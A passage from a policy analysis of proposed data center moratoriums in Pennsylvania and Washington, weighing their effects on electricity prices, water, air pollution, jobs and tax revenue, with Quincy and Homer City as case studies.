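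Developers could also cancel out the savings by building elsewhere in PJM's region. A data center built in Ohio instead of Pennsylvania adds demand to the same auction and raises the same price. PJM already expects the most growth in its western zone, which includes utilities in Illinois, Ohio, Indiana and Kentucky, and unusually fast growth in Dominion's territory. Pennsylvania's legislature has no power over these places. A Pennsylvania moratorium would reduce the pressure on prices only if projects left PJM's region or were never built.

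The cap makes a small reduction even less useful. In July, customers would have paid about $555 without the cap, instead of $325. A pause that lowered the uncapped price to $450 would have saved them nothing, though it would still have reduced the shortage.

Timing is a bigger problem for SB 1359. If a bill like it took effect on July 1, 2027, the three-year pause would end on July 1, 2030. PJM plans to hold the auction for 2029–30 on December 9, 2026, and the one for 2030–31 in May 2027, so the main auctions covering the entire pause would take place before it began. The next auction would probably be in 2028 and set prices starting in June 2031, eleven months after approvals resumed.

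Customers could benefit sooner. If a moratorium looked likely to pass, utilities might remove Pennsylvania projects from their forecasts before the May 2027 auction. PJM can also adjust its purchases in smaller follow-up auctions. And data centers that don't open cannot raise the daily price of energy or require new transmission lines. But households' capacity charges would not fall as soon as the governor signed the bill.

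On bills, the best argument for a pause is probably that it would give power plants time to catch up with demand. But a new gas plant now takes longer than the three years a pause would last, and a pause might discourage some investors from building one. Lahvis and colleagues found that uncertainty about future data center demand already makes investors reluctant. A separate auction for data centers would address the shared price more directly and would apply in all thirteen states.

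In Washington, a pause would protect customers more reliably, since a utility that doesn't have to serve a new data center doesn't have to buy expensive power for it. The benefit would be largest where a utility still charged everyone the average cost, and smaller in Seattle, where large new customers must now pay more. Because Washington's utilities trade power with their neighbors, data centers built in Oregon instead would compete for much of the same power. A pause would therefore do more to limit regional prices if Oregon adopted one too.

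## What do data centers do to water, air and land in the two states?

The cost of electricity spreads across a whole region, but water use, exhaust and noise mostly affect the people near a site. How much they do depends on how the site is cooled and where its power comes from. In Quincy, Washington, the evidence supports concern about diesel exhaust more than concern about water. In Pennsylvania, the largest air pollution figures are for a gas plant planned for a data center campus.

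### Two ways to cool a server

Nearly all the electricity a server draws turns into heat. Evaporative cooling removes that heat by evaporating water. A gallon of water absorbs about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat as it evaporates, so a 1 MW data center cooled entirely this way would lose about 400 gallons an hour, or 9,600 gallons a day. Its total use would be higher, because evaporation leaves salt behind and operators have to drain the salty water and replace it.

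A closed-loop system recirculates the same liquid and needs little new water once full. But the fans and compressors that release its heat into warm air usually use more electricity than an evaporative system would. Some sites also connect a closed indoor loop to evaporative equipment outside, so a town can't tell from the term "closed-loop" alone how much water a project will use.

Generating the extra electricity can also require water. The gas plant planned at Homer City, in western Pennsylvania, would have seven cooling towers for its steam turbines, according to Haley's *Plan Approval No. 32-00457A* (2025). In Washington, more demand for hydropower can hurt efforts to rebuild fish populations, according to the Data Center Workgroup's *Tax Revenue & Economic Development Subgroup Findings*.

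Water use also depends on the weather. Some coolers at Microsoft's Washington sites use water for less than half the year, while others use it all year, according to Microsoft (2025). When the temperature passes 85°F, water flows through the system two to five times before what hasn't evaporated goes to a treatment plant. A site's yearly total can therefore look small even if it needs a lot of water on the hottest days, when farms and households do too.

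### How much water Quincy's data centers use

Quincy used about 2.2 billion gallons of water in 2021. Bob Davis, an engineer who worked on the city's water recycling system, said in The Spokesman-Review's *Quincy debuts industrial wastewater reuse systems* that nearly all of it was pumped from deep aquifers.

| User | Share of Quincy's water | Million gallons a year |
|---|---|---|
| Food processing | 50–60% | 1,100–1,320 |
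| Homes and other businesses | 30–35% | 660–770 |
| Data centers | 10–15% | 220–330 |

Davis said the whole city's water would supply 30,000 people, so the data centers' share would supply 3,000 to 4,500. That is a lot for a town of about 8,000, but food processors used at least three times as much. If a crop needs three feet of irrigation water over a season, the data centers' share could have irrigated roughly 225 to 340 acres.

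The recycling system opened in June 2021 and cleans used cooling water for data centers to reuse. Estimates of the drinking water it saves differ widely. A World Bank case study gives 138 million gallons a year. KPQ's *City of Quincy Saves 260 Million Gallons Originally Designated to Cool Microsoft’s* gives 260 million, though that seems to include canal water the city obtained as a substitute. Davis's estimate was 380 million, according to Microsoft's *Partnering with the City of Quincy to open Washington’s first industrial water*. By his other figures, that is more than all the city's data centers used in 2021, so he may have been allowing for growth.

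Microsoft says the water reuse system in Quincy, Washington, cut the company's drinking water use there by an average of 97 percent. The city's data centers still needed some water from drinking-water wells, according to Featherstone (2021), in *Quincy system will reuse lots and lots of water*.

Columbia Riverkeeper's *Data Centers on the River* (2026) claims that data centers along the Columbia are threatening water supplies. The Quincy figures don't support this claim very well, but Quincy may be a favorable case because Microsoft paid for much of its $31 million recycling system. A small town whose data center won't pay for recycling could have a harder time.

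In Pennsylvania, state representative Joe Webster proposed that developers notify the state before building any data center that would use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day over 30 days (Spotlight PA, 2026). They would also have to say where the water would come from. That much water would supply about 500 people at Quincy's rate of use.

A data center cooled only by evaporation would pass that threshold at a little over 10 MW. At full power, a 300 MW campus cooled the same way would evaporate about 2.9 million gallons a day, roughly what 14,000 people use. It might use very little water if it had a sealed system that released its heat to dry air. The cooling design therefore matters at least as much as the size when a township reviews a proposal.

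### Diesel generators in Quincy

Data center operators promise customers that the servers will stay on during a power failure. Batteries can cover a short interruption, and diesel generators take over in a longer one. Operators also run the generators regularly to test them, which causes pollution even in years without an outage.

State permits limit how long generators can run. Some years ago, Quincy's permits allowed an average of 103 hours a year for each generator, according to Computerwoche's *Emissions from Microsoft, Dell data centers worry residents*. At the full allowance, the generators would have run for a combined 40 hours a day, which implies there were about 140 of them. The number has probably grown since. Microsoft asked to add 72 at once in 2018, according to Mire's *Microsoft wants to add 72 generators at data center*.

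Washington's Department of Ecology reviews a model of the health risk before it approves a large group of generators. The department's *Health Impact Assessment Recommendation Document for Sabey Intergate Quincy Data Center* (2020) explains that a project may add no more than 10 cancer cases per million people exposed. In 2017 the company Vantage proposed 17 generators with a modeled risk of 9.9 per million. "Vantage proposed emissions that got them just under," Gary Palcisko, a toxicologist at the department, told the Columbia Basin Herald. In October 2025 the department found that 13 new generators at Sabey's Quincy campus also met the limit, and that the risk of other illnesses was acceptable (Washington Department of Ecology's *Health Impact Assessment Review* (2025)).

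These risks are small. If all of Quincy's 8,500 residents had the maximum exposure, a project at the limit would be expected to cause fewer than 0.1 extra cases of cancer. The department assumes that about 400,000 of every million Americans will get cancer anyway.

But the limit applies to each project separately, so several projects could each pass while their combined risk at some homes exceeded 10 per million. The department eventually studied the town as a whole in *Health Risks from Diesel Emissions in the Quincy Area* (Palcisko, 2020). A state appeals board had required an earlier study of five data centers, and the 2020 study built on it. In August 2025 the department also assessed the risk from sites with up to 21 generators, for the general order that would replace some individual reviews (Washington Department of Ecology, *Health Impact Assessment Data Center General Order*, 2025).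 A standard review may be adequate for a site far from other data centers, but it is less suitable for Quincy.

Danna Dal Porto, who had lived in Quincy for 39 years, told the state that she could see a "pink cloud of diesel" over town when a layer of warm air trapped pollution near the ground. She blamed the industry the state had allowed into the valley. Her account is good evidence that the air is sometimes bad, but tractors and trucks burn diesel there too, and nobody could tell by looking how much came from data centers. Former mayor Patty Martin argued that Quincy's generators should have the same pollution controls other Washington cities require.

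Pennsylvania may tighten its own rules. In *Executive Order 2026-05* (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026), Governor Shapiro told regulators to examine whether they adequately account for many generators running near each other.

### The gas plant at Homer City

Some developers want to generate all their own power because the grid can't supply it soon enough. Sabey's Quincy campus can draw at most 70 MW from the local utility, and one of its data halls is empty until the company finds more power, according to Cascade PBS's *The Newsfeed* (2026). In Pennsylvania, where gas is plentiful, a developer can build a gas plant next to the data center.

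The largest such plan is at Homer City, the site of a former coal plant, where Homer City Generation wants to install 17 gas turbines with a total capacity of 4,678 MW. The power would serve a 3,200-acre AI data center campus, according to the environmental group PennFuture (2025). The state approved the plant's air permit in November 2025, before anyone had confirmed a data center for the site, so regulators did not assess pollution from the data centers' own generators.

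The plant could emit up to 1,143 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides and 1,105 tons of carbon monoxide a year, according to Pennsylvania DEP's *Comment Response Document* (2025). The limits Haley lists for each turbine add up to about 838 tons of fine particles.

The state compared these amounts with the coal plant's emissions in 2021 and 2022. On that basis, nitrogen oxides would fall by 889 tons a year, so the rules did not require the company to model their effect on the surrounding air. The comparison is legally valid, but it is a poor guide to how the air would change for neighbors. The coal plant stopped producing power in 2023, so the gas plant would add as much as 1,143 tons compared with current conditions.

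The gas plant's modeled cancer risk is low, at 0.54 per million where exposure is greatest. Pennsylvania's benchmark is 10 per million. Vantage's 17 diesel generators in Quincy, Washington, had a modeled risk about 18 times the plant's, though this comparison is rough because the two states' models may differ. Still, a row of diesel engines close to homes can pose a larger cancer risk than a huge gas plant with tall stacks and modern controls. Fine particles also harm the heart and lungs. Pennsylvania modeled those separately and concluded that the air would stay within national standards.

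About 200 people attended a hearing on the permit in September 2025, TribLive reported. After the public comments, the state required tests of the turbines' fine-particle emissions every two years instead of every five. In December, PennFuture and two other groups appealed the permit, arguing that the state had accepted a flawed method of estimating emissions and had not involved the community enough, according to The Allegheny Front. The state authorized engines for the construction work in June 2026 (Pennsylvania DEP's *General Permit (BAQ-GPA/GP-11) for Nonroad Engines* (2026)), so the appeal had evidently not halted the project.

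Other on-site plants are much smaller. In January 2026 the state approved 15 gas generators for a computing center in Clearfield County and limited their nitrogen oxide emissions to about 20 tons a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Pennsylvania Approves 15 On-Site Gas Generators Backing AI Data Center in Clearfield* (2026). Homer City's maximum is 57 times as high.

### Does Homer City raise or lower greenhouse gas emissions?

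An opponent of the Homer City plant told TribLive the plant would increase greenhouse gas emissions by more than 300 percent. The company said it would cut them by about 60 percent per megawatt-hour. The state found that maximum annual emissions would fall by about 7 percent, from 18.96 million tons to 17.55 million.

All three could be correct. The company's figure is per unit of electricity, and the new plant would produce far more than the old one. The state compared what each plant would emit if it ran at full power all year. The opponent probably started from what the coal plant actually emitted near the end, when it ran much less.

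The new plant's effect on the climate depends mostly on what it would replace, which these comparisons don't account for. Emissions could fall if it displaced coal power elsewhere, but if it only supplied data centers that would not otherwise exist, nearly everything it emitted would be extra.

### Washington's clean electricity law

New data centers make it harder for Washington's utilities to meet the state's 2030 and 2045 clean electricity deadlines, because the utilities have to find clean power for the data centers while also replacing the fossil fuels they already use. Zachariah Baker of the NW Energy Coalition compared the forecast growth in data centers and chip factories to adding two to four Seattles to the Northwest's grid by 2030 (Nickelsburg (2025), in *Should Washington’s data centers generate their own clean energy to get tax*).

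In Grant County, where Quincy is, data centers use 37 percent of the energy, against 6 percent statewide, according to Inside Climate News' *More Than Half of Washington State’s Data Centers Are Located in Environmental*. The county once had surplus hydropower to sell. But ProPublica reported that within about six years the county might have to choose between breaking the clean electricity law and risking rolling blackouts.

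Washington also has a shrinking cap on greenhouse gas emissions, which covers imported electricity as well as power plants in the state. In theory, data centers can't raise total emissions under the cap, because if utilities burn more gas for them, other emitters have to cut back. That would make the cap more expensive to meet. Utilities receive free emission allowances based on forecasts that include data centers, which protects their customers from some of this cost.

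In late 2025, state law was unclear about data centers that built their own gas plants instead of using the grid. SB 5982, passed in 2026, should resolve at least part of that uncertainty by holding large customers to the same deadlines as utilities.

Washington needs more clean power for electric cars and heating as well as for data centers. According to the workgroup, data center operators and renewable energy developers have together bought or built many times more clean energy worldwide than the state's utilities have. A pause would give utilities time, but the wind farms and transmission lines would still have to be built.

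### Noise and land

Most data center noise comes from cooling fans and, during tests and outages, from generators. A town that asks for dry cooling to save water may get more fans. Sound from a single machine drops by about six decibels each time the distance doubles, while noise from a wide campus fades more slowly. Moving a single machine from 250 to 1,000 feet away cuts its noise by about 12 decibels, which most people would hear as less than half as loud.

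This is why rules on distance and noise matter so much to neighbors. Senator Muth voted against a budget measure in July partly because it had no such rules, according to *State keeps tabs on data centers* (Swift, 2026). At Homer City, PennFuture warned of noise and odors, while the state concluded that the plant would be far enough from its neighbors to limit both. These are predictions about a plant that doesn't exist yet. Measurements at nearby homes will be more useful once it is running.

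The effect on land depends on how it was used before. The Homer City power plant would occupy about 200 acres of old industrial land, a much smaller loss than the same area of farmland. The company estimated that a comparable solar project would need 13,380 acres. Campaigners who want data centers to run on clean power face a tradeoff, because some of that power takes a lot of land.

Residents of Grant County, where local hydropower can no longer meet demand, told Inside Climate News that they were losing land to expanding transmission lines. Even so, data centers cause less tension in Quincy than elsewhere, partly because residents can see what the tax money has built, according to OPB's *A small town in Central Washington is Microsoft’s answer to the data* (2026).

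### Who lives near Washington's data centers?

In its July report, Front and Centered tried to find out who bears these burdens by comparing data center locations with a state map. The map's scores combine hazards such as pesticides and poor water quality with information about residents, including race and poverty.

Race can raise an area's score, so the report's two main findings, one about areas with high scores and the other about areas with many people of color, are less independent than they look. The report also counts locations, which gives a small server building the same weight as a large campus, although their effects are very different.

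In the report's interviews with community groups, Sibongile Chadyiwa of Immigrant Guide said many families were already choosing between electricity, groceries and rent. She was not against technology, but did not want growth at those families' expense. The interviews show what community groups fear and suggest what the state should measure, but they don't establish how much harm data centers have caused.

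Jamie Hearn of Front and Centered also complained that approvals happen in a "piecemeal way." Quincy's diesel permits are a good example. A law requiring one combined review would address her complaint more directly than a pause, but a pause would keep the state from approving more projects before such a law passed.

### What Pennsylvania's reporting law will reveal

Columbia Riverkeeper accuses technology companies of keeping their energy and water use secret. Washington's House voted 51–41 for a bill that would have made data centers disclose both, GeekWire reported, but the bill did not become law. Ferguson's new proposal includes a similar requirement, according to Sundberg.

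Pennsylvania already requires data centers with a peak capacity above 10 MW to file reports. The legislature passed the requirement as part of Act 21 of 2026, which Shapiro signed on July 12 (LegiScan's *PA SB146* (2026)). The first reports are due by July 1, 2027, and data centers must pay $10,000 for every day they are late.

Under Shapiro's executive order, the reports must give electricity, natural gas and water use for each month of the previous calendar year. They must also state the water source, the highest daily use, and whether the water was for cooling. These figures would show whether a site strains a town's water supply mostly in summer.

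Residents may not see all of this. The state must publish a yearly report on combined energy and water trends, according to the trade publication ESG Dive (2026), but a statewide total would not help someone worried about one creek. Hanbidge said the law contained only a "very limited portion" of a House bill under which the state would have published the companies' reports. Environmental advocates called the new requirement positive but not especially meaningful (Huangpu, 2026, *Lawmakers up transparency for data centers, leave $2B tax exemption untouched*).

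The required contents also leave out noise levels and the hours that backup generators run. A proposed data center has no past use to report, so its neighbors would still depend on the developer's estimates when officials decide whether to approve it.

If a three-year pause began on July 1, 2027, the state would receive four rounds of reports by the day it ended. These reports would give officials much better figures for existing data centers. But the pause would keep most new campuses from opening, so officials would learn less about the very large sites that worry campaigners most.

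## What would a pause cost in jobs, investment and tax revenue?

A three-year pause would most hurt construction workers and small towns that hope to gain a tax base like Quincy's. The state governments would lose less, because both exempt most data center equipment from sales tax. The industry's best-known job figures are a poor measure of these losses, because most of the jobs included depend on data centers that already operate.

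### The case against a pause

Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, told WHYY that the industry supported 129,600 jobs in Pennsylvania in 2024, contributed $19.6 billion to the state's GDP and generated $1.9 billion in state and local taxes. He argued that the state should not change its rules midstream for responsible projects, because companies and communities had made plans based on them.

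Much more investment could follow. Three projects listed in *The Case for Data Centers*, a paper from the PA Chamber, the state's main business lobby, total $51 billion. If Pennsylvania stops issuing permits, other states will welcome these projects.

The August essay in The Seattle Times argues more broadly that the benefits of data centers far outweigh the drawbacks. Hospital records, 911 dispatch and payroll depend on data centers as much as AI does. The fiber-optic lines that companies build for them can also bring broadband to rural homes, as Meta's 165-mile route across Indiana may do. Its main economic argument is that the benefits compound, because taxes from the first buildings pay for schools and hospitals that make the town richer, so a pause loses years of growth. The essay adds that electric rates, water standards and noise rules can address each complaint separately, and that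 officials can study the effects without halting applications.

Washington's workgroup has already shown that the last point is right. The essay is less convincing when it warns that distant servers will hurt Seattle's poorest residents by making AI slower, because a signal takes only a few milliseconds to travel by fiber from Seattle to Quincy and back. Whether the benefits compound depends on how typical Quincy is.

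### Where the 129,600 jobs come from

The accounting firm PwC produced the Pennsylvania figures for the coalition. Its *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2026) starts with people who work in the industry, then uses a model of how industries buy from one another to estimate jobs at suppliers. It adds the jobs, such as those in shops and restaurants, that depend on both groups of workers spending their pay. It treats construction and equipment purchases the same way.

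| Pennsylvania, 2024 | Jobs |
|---|---|
| In the data center industry itself | 29,640 |
| At suppliers and from household spending, due to operations | 51,550 |
| Due to construction and equipment purchases | 48,410 |
| Total | 129,600 |

PwC warns that although the industry supports these jobs, it did not necessarily create them. If a data center had never opened, some of its electricians would have worked elsewhere and still spent their wages. The model leaves this out, along with labor shortages and price changes.

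Even the number of direct jobs depends heavily on how a direct job is defined. The US Census Bureau counted 13,452 data center jobs in Pennsylvania in early 2024, according to Axios' *Data centers to test limits of grid and growth* (2025). PwC's figure is more than twice as high because it includes people who do similar work at other kinds of IT companies. PwC adopted this wider definition only in its latest report, which gives 38,550 direct jobs and 108,550 in total for Washington in 2023. Its previous report gave 8,990 and 47,960 for the same year, as the Washington State Department of Revenue panel noted.

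A pause on new data centers would not close existing ones, so about 81,000 of Pennsylvania's 129,600 jobs would not be directly at risk. Some of the other 48,000 would also continue, because operators replace their servers every three to five years. Shapiro said in August that no AI data centers were running in the state yet, so the jobs in the table come almost entirely from an older, smaller kind of data center than those campaigners want to stop.

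### Permanent jobs at each site

The promises for individual projects are a better measure of what a pause would delay.

| Project in Pennsylvania | Investment | Permanent jobs promised | Investment per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $20 billion | 1,250 or more | Up to $16 million |
| Blackstone/QTS | $25 billion | 3,000 | $8 million |
| CoreWeave, Lancaster County | $6 billion | 175 | $34 million |

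These figures come from PA Chamber, which also expects 6,000 construction-related jobs from the QTS project and 600 from CoreWeave's.

The Pittsburgh Technology Council, another business group, forecasts nearly 8,300 permanent jobs in Pennsylvania's data centers by 2036 if developers build all of the more than 7,196 MW they have announced. That is a little over one job per megawatt, so a 300 MW campus would employ a few hundred people. PwC found far more direct jobs in 2024, 29,640, because it used a wider definition. If Shapiro is right that many proposals are speculative, the 2036 total will be lower than the forecast.

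### What happened in counties that got a data center

Several researchers have compared counties with and without data centers. This gives a better estimate of how many jobs data centers add, but their results differ.

Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities and rural economies barely feel a dent*, found that employment eventually rose by about 3.5 percent on average after a county's first data center opened. In metropolitan counties, employment rose by 4.1 percent and wages by 5.5 percent, but the effects on both were negligible in less populous counties. One possible reason is that workers in less developed areas often lack the skills the industry wants, according to Georgia auditors cited in WABE's *State report says data centers a boon to economy despite tax giveaway*.

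The Seattle Times essay relies on a different study, from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, and cites gains of 4 to 5 percent in private employment and 3 to 4 percent in wages. Brookings has since revised those results using a larger sample. Its *New evidence on data center employment effects* (2026) estimates roughly 100 to 200 extra jobs in a typical county, no change in wages and a 2 to 5 percent rise in home prices.

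The Brookings researchers compared places that got a data center with places where a developer announced one and then canceled it. This is probably the fairer test, because counties that attract data centers were already growing faster than others. But the comparison includes only 52 canceled projects, so the estimates are rough.

Studies using other methods have had mixed results. In *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, Hicks found about 195 extra nonresidential construction jobs per data center in Texas, but no clear net gain in the information sector, where most of the permanent jobs would be. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* used historical fiber routes to separate the effect of data centers from other growth, and found gains in total employment, construction and payrolls.

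A rural county's first large data center would probably bring construction work and at most a few hundred permanent jobs. That could still matter a great deal in a place with few other employers.

### What the unions say

Building trades unions have been among the most effective opponents of a pause. They influenced or helped defeat restrictions in Pennsylvania, Illinois, Colorado and Maine, according to *Labor Unions Shape State Data Center Policy Debates* (2026) by SMACNA, a trade association of sheet metal contractors. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) asks its members across the country to oppose moratorium bills, according to E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*. The union says bans eliminate well-paid construction jobs and cost communities tax revenue.

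Rob Bair, president of the Pennsylvania Building and Construction Trades Council, thinks communities should bargain with developers. He told Spotlight PA (2026) that towns could ask for a better design or millions in school funding, since those that never ask get nothing. This is good advice for a township that can withhold approval, but Pennsylvania's zoning rules reduce townships' bargaining power by requiring them to allow data centers somewhere.

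In Washington, the unions have a strong argument about unemployment. The three-quarters of building trades unions that reported to a state Department of Revenue panel counted nearly 9,955 construction workers out of work at the start of 2025. More than 1,700 of them were apprentices, who can't finish their training without job sites. In July 2025, the IBEW counted 1,000 electricians working on data center projects and another 2,000 without work.

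These numbers weaken the criticism of PwC's model, because a new project is more likely to add jobs than to draw workers from other sites when electricians are unemployed. A delay hurts these workers even if the project starts in 2030, because an apprentice can't wait three years for the hours needed to qualify.

Other unions support a pause. About half a dozen leaders of unions in the AFL-CIO, the country's largest labor federation, joined Senator Bernie Sanders in April when he called for a national moratorium, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use*. The Seattle Education Association and Unite Here Local 8, which represents hospitality workers, signed the May letter asking Seattle's council for a pause (Food & Water Watch's *25+ Groups Call on City Council To Pass Data Center Moratorium* (2026)). Some union members expect AI to take their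 jobs, and construction work for electricians doesn't ease that fear.

### Quincy before and after

Quincy is the best evidence for the industry's case. The Washington State Department of Revenue panel compared 2006, before data centers arrived, with 2025.

| | 2006 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed value of Grant County's ten largest taxpayers | $313 million | $6.14 billion |
| Tax they paid | $4.2 million | $54.3 million |
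| Quincy's city property tax per $1,000 of value | $3.12 | $0.88 |
| Direct data center jobs in Quincy | None | About 900 |

Taxes from the ten largest taxpayers rose almost 13-fold, an increase of 1,178 percent. The panel and the Seattle Times essay both put the increase at nearly 1,300 percent, apparently by treating the ratio of the new total to the old one as the increase. Three of the ten taxpayers in 2025 were not data centers, and the dollar figures are not adjusted for inflation, but neither point changes the result much.

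A city can lower its tax rate when it has more property to tax. On a house assessed at $300,000, Quincy's city tax would be $936 a year at the 2006 rate and $263 at the 2025 rate. The essay's figure of a roughly 70 percent drop in residents' property tax rates applies only to the city's share of the bill. In East Wenatchee, another town with a cluster of data centers, the rate on one property the panel examined fell from $9.82 to $7.82 per $1,000 in two years, a drop of about 20 percent.

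Quincy also now has a new high school, hospital, fire station and city hall, as well as new wastewater pipes. Sidewalks line about 80 percent of its streets, up from about 5 percent. Voters had to approve borrowing for some of the projects, including the high school, but the data centers' share of the property tax made it easier for residents to say yes.

About 900 jobs is a lot for a town of 8,500, even if some workers live elsewhere. According to the essay, poverty also fell by roughly half in a decade. Data centers probably helped, but Quincy also has a large food processing industry, and nobody has worked out how much each contributed.

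Few towns can expect the same result. Quincy had very cheap hydropower and attracted one data center after another for almost 20 years. Yue and Zeng found that counties with several data centers gained more than counties with only one. Washington taxes the servers as well as the buildings, so a town in Pennsylvania can't assume that a campus of the same size would pay as much.

A pause would leave Quincy's existing tax base in place, but towns that have approved their first campus, or are about to, would have to wait for the tax revenue.

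### What Washington gives up in sales tax

Companies that use Washington's 2010 sales tax exemption for rural counties must create a minimum number of well-paid jobs or repay the tax. That exemption and the 2022 one for the urban counties around Seattle both cover servers and power equipment, but companies still pay sales tax on a building's shell and cooling system.

JLARC's *Data Center Equipment* (2017), a review by the legislature's auditors, estimates that the rural exemption saved companies $53.3 million a year and required them to create 260 jobs, or $205,000 a year for each job. In fiscal year 2016, the companies saved about $57 million in sales tax and paid about $22 million in property tax.

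Whether the public gained or lost from the exemption depends on how many data centers would have come without it. The auditors calculated that the exemption paid for itself only if it caused at least 72 percent of the investment, but they found no objective way to measure that share. They still recommended keeping it because it had met the legislature's stated aim of increasing investment and property tax in rural counties.

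The benefits and costs were also shared unevenly. The state gave up about $45 million in sales tax that year and received about $4 million in property tax, while local governments gave up $12 million and received nearly $18 million. Taxpayers in the rest of Washington helped pay for Quincy's new buildings and got much less in return.

The urban exemption has a weaker record. Whitaker, van Moorsel and Thomas (2026) found in *2026 tax preference review* that it saved companies $42.4 million from 2023 to 2026. The companies reported 53 well-paid permanent jobs, at a cost of about $800,000 each, and nearly 300 temporary construction jobs. Nobody had used the exemption to build a new data center, so the auditors recommended letting it expire. Centeris says the exemption did help its existing site in Puyallup, where it credits the tax break with filling a vacant building. That project employed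 130 union electricians over 21 months.

Estimates of the tax exemptions' total cost differ because they cover different purchases and periods. Data centers and their tenants reported saving more than $118 million in 2023, according to the Washington State Department of Revenue panel. The state expects the 2026 repeal of the exemption for replacement equipment to raise $63.1 million in the first year and $143.9 million over the following two years, GeekWire (2026) reported. Governor Ferguson's office estimates that the repeal will raise $60 million a year. The remaining exemption, which Ferguson wants to end, is worth a little over $25 million a year, according to Robinson.

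The exemptions that have ended and those that remain total $85 million to $97 million a year, or up to $194 million over a two-year state budget. Claims of almost $200 million and less than $100 million can therefore both be right, since the first covers two years and the second covers one. The companies' figure of $118 million is higher than the annual range, probably because it includes local sales tax.

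Diorio called the 2026 change a "self-inflicted hit to the state's economy." Republican state senator Drew MacEwen opposes ending the rest of the exemption and told a radio show that the state could find $25 million without driving away another industry.

### Pennsylvania's unlimited exemption

In 2016 Pennsylvania began offering data centers a sales tax refund, capped at $5 million a year statewide. In 2021 the legislature removed the cap and replaced the refund with an exemption, so companies never pay the 6 percent tax. In return, a company in one of the larger counties must eventually invest at least $100 million and create at least 45 jobs. The exemption covers building materials as well as equipment, and twelve projects had it as of February, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

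Pennsylvania's data center tax exemption cost an estimated $41 million in the 2024–25 fiscal year, and the Shapiro administration expects that to reach $517 million by 2030–31. *Data center tax break created to boost economy, add jobs in Pa* (Huangpu and Caruso, 2026) puts the projected total at about $2 billion by mid-2031.

These forecasts are unreliable because neither buyers nor sellers have to report exempt purchases at the time of sale. In 2022, the state predicted that the exemption would cost $89 million in the 2026–27 fiscal year. It changed that forecast to $45 million in 2025 and $188 million in 2026. Georgia expected to lose $327 million in one year, but the loss was closer to $2.5 billion.

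If a $6 billion project like CoreWeave's spent half its money on tax-exempt purchases, the exemption would cost $180 million in tax revenue, or about $1 million for each of the project's 175 permanent jobs.

The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies* (2026) objects to calling this exemption a subsidy. Most states exempt factory machinery from sales tax, and the group, which campaigns for lower taxes, sees servers as the same kind of equipment. That is a reasonable principle for designing a sales tax, but a state with a large deficit still needs to know whether the exemption attracts enough investment to be worth $2 billion.

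Pennsylvania's House voted in June to repeal the exemption, with only four Republicans and one Democrat opposed, according to Spotlight PA (2026). But the budget passed in July kept the exemption, Huangpu (2026) reported.

A moratorium would not recover this money, because companies that can't build data centers won't buy servers for the state to tax. Repealing the exemption would raise revenue, but only from projects that still went ahead. Because of the exemption, a pause would cost Pennsylvania little in sales tax on construction and equipment. The state would lose more in income tax from the people who would have built and run the data centers.

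### Delayed projects and lost projects

A delay costs a town much less than losing a project. Suppose a campus would pay $5 million a year in local taxes for 20 years. If money received a year later is worth 5 percent less, those payments are worth about $62 million today. Starting three years later reduces that to about $54 million, a loss of $8.5 million. If the developer builds in Ohio instead, the town loses the $62 million. If there is a one-in-four chance of that, and otherwise a three-year delay, the expected loss is about $22 million.

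The cost of a pause therefore depends mostly on how many developers would leave, and nobody appears to have counted them. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 projects in the US in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Urbanist, but that total doesn't separate blocked projects from delayed ones.

Microsoft and Yahoo stopped building data centers in Grant County, Washington, after the state attorney general agreed in December 2007 that data centers could not use the sales tax exemption for manufacturers. Microsoft resumed expanding there after the legislature passed a new exemption in 2010, and its Quincy campus now has more than 20 buildings. For Microsoft, at least, the interruption was only a delay. But the company already had a site and cheap power in Quincy, and most developers affected by a statewide pause would have much less reason to return.

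Studies of tax breaks give mixed evidence on how easily companies move. According to the Washington panel, audits in Virginia and Georgia concluded that up to 90 percent of data center investment would not have happened without the states' tax exemptions. Brookings found that incentives amount to only about 2 percent of construction investment in counties with hyperscale data centers, and that companies choose those sites for power, land and fiber. It also found that incentives may matter more to companies that rent out server space. A three-year wait might drive away even companies that would accept a slightly higher tax bill.

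Seattle's experience is also inconclusive. Joe Nguyen, who heads the city's chamber of commerce, told Axios (2026) that projects could move elsewhere, so restrictions would do little to reduce energy demand. But South Seattle Emerald's *What AI Data Centers Could Mean for South Seattle Communities* (2026) reports that one of the developers, Sabey, withdrew before the council acted, and that the proposals were still exploratory, with no permit applications. It is therefore hard to know whether the city lost data centers or only inquiries.

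The same problem affects any estimate for Pennsylvania. A speculative project with no financing or power supply would probably never have paid taxes or hired anyone, so the state would lose little by pausing it. Pausing serious projects is a bigger concern, but some of them would be hard to move. Amazon is building next to a nuclear plant in Berwick, and the Homer City campus depends on its own gas plant. A developer who needs only land and a grid connection could move to Ohio much more easily.

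## What have the two governors offered instead of a moratorium?

Both governors would let developers keep building if they meet conditions. Pennsylvania's Josh Shapiro put his conditions in an executive order on August 18, 2026, and they already affect permits there. Washington's Bob Ferguson announced his on November 30, and most of them will take effect only if the legislature passes them in 2027. A developer can refuse Shapiro's conditions and still build, so they are looser than several news reports suggested.

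### How Shapiro changed course

Shapiro courted technology companies for most of his first term. When he announced Amazon's $20 billion investment in June 2025, he spoke of a "battle for supremacy" in AI between the United States and China, Huangpu reported. He also attended a summit with US Senator Dave McCormick at which companies announced $90 billion of investment in data centers, power plants and related projects. Nine data center projects got into Fast Track, his program to speed up permits.

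By February 3, 2026, Shapiro was more cautious. "We need to be selective about the projects that get built here," he said in his budget address, where he introduced the Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) standards. His administration published the details on May 27, according to DLA Piper's *Pennsylvania executive order establishes state compliance framework* (2026), though Huangpu dates them to June. At that point the standards were voluntary. Developers who met them would get faster permits, and Shapiro asked lawmakers to limit the state's tax breaks to those developers.

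The legislature did not do so. Shapiro said the House had passed the GRID requirements with votes from both parties but the Senate would not take them up. Power Magazine quoted him as saying this left him "no other option" but executive action.

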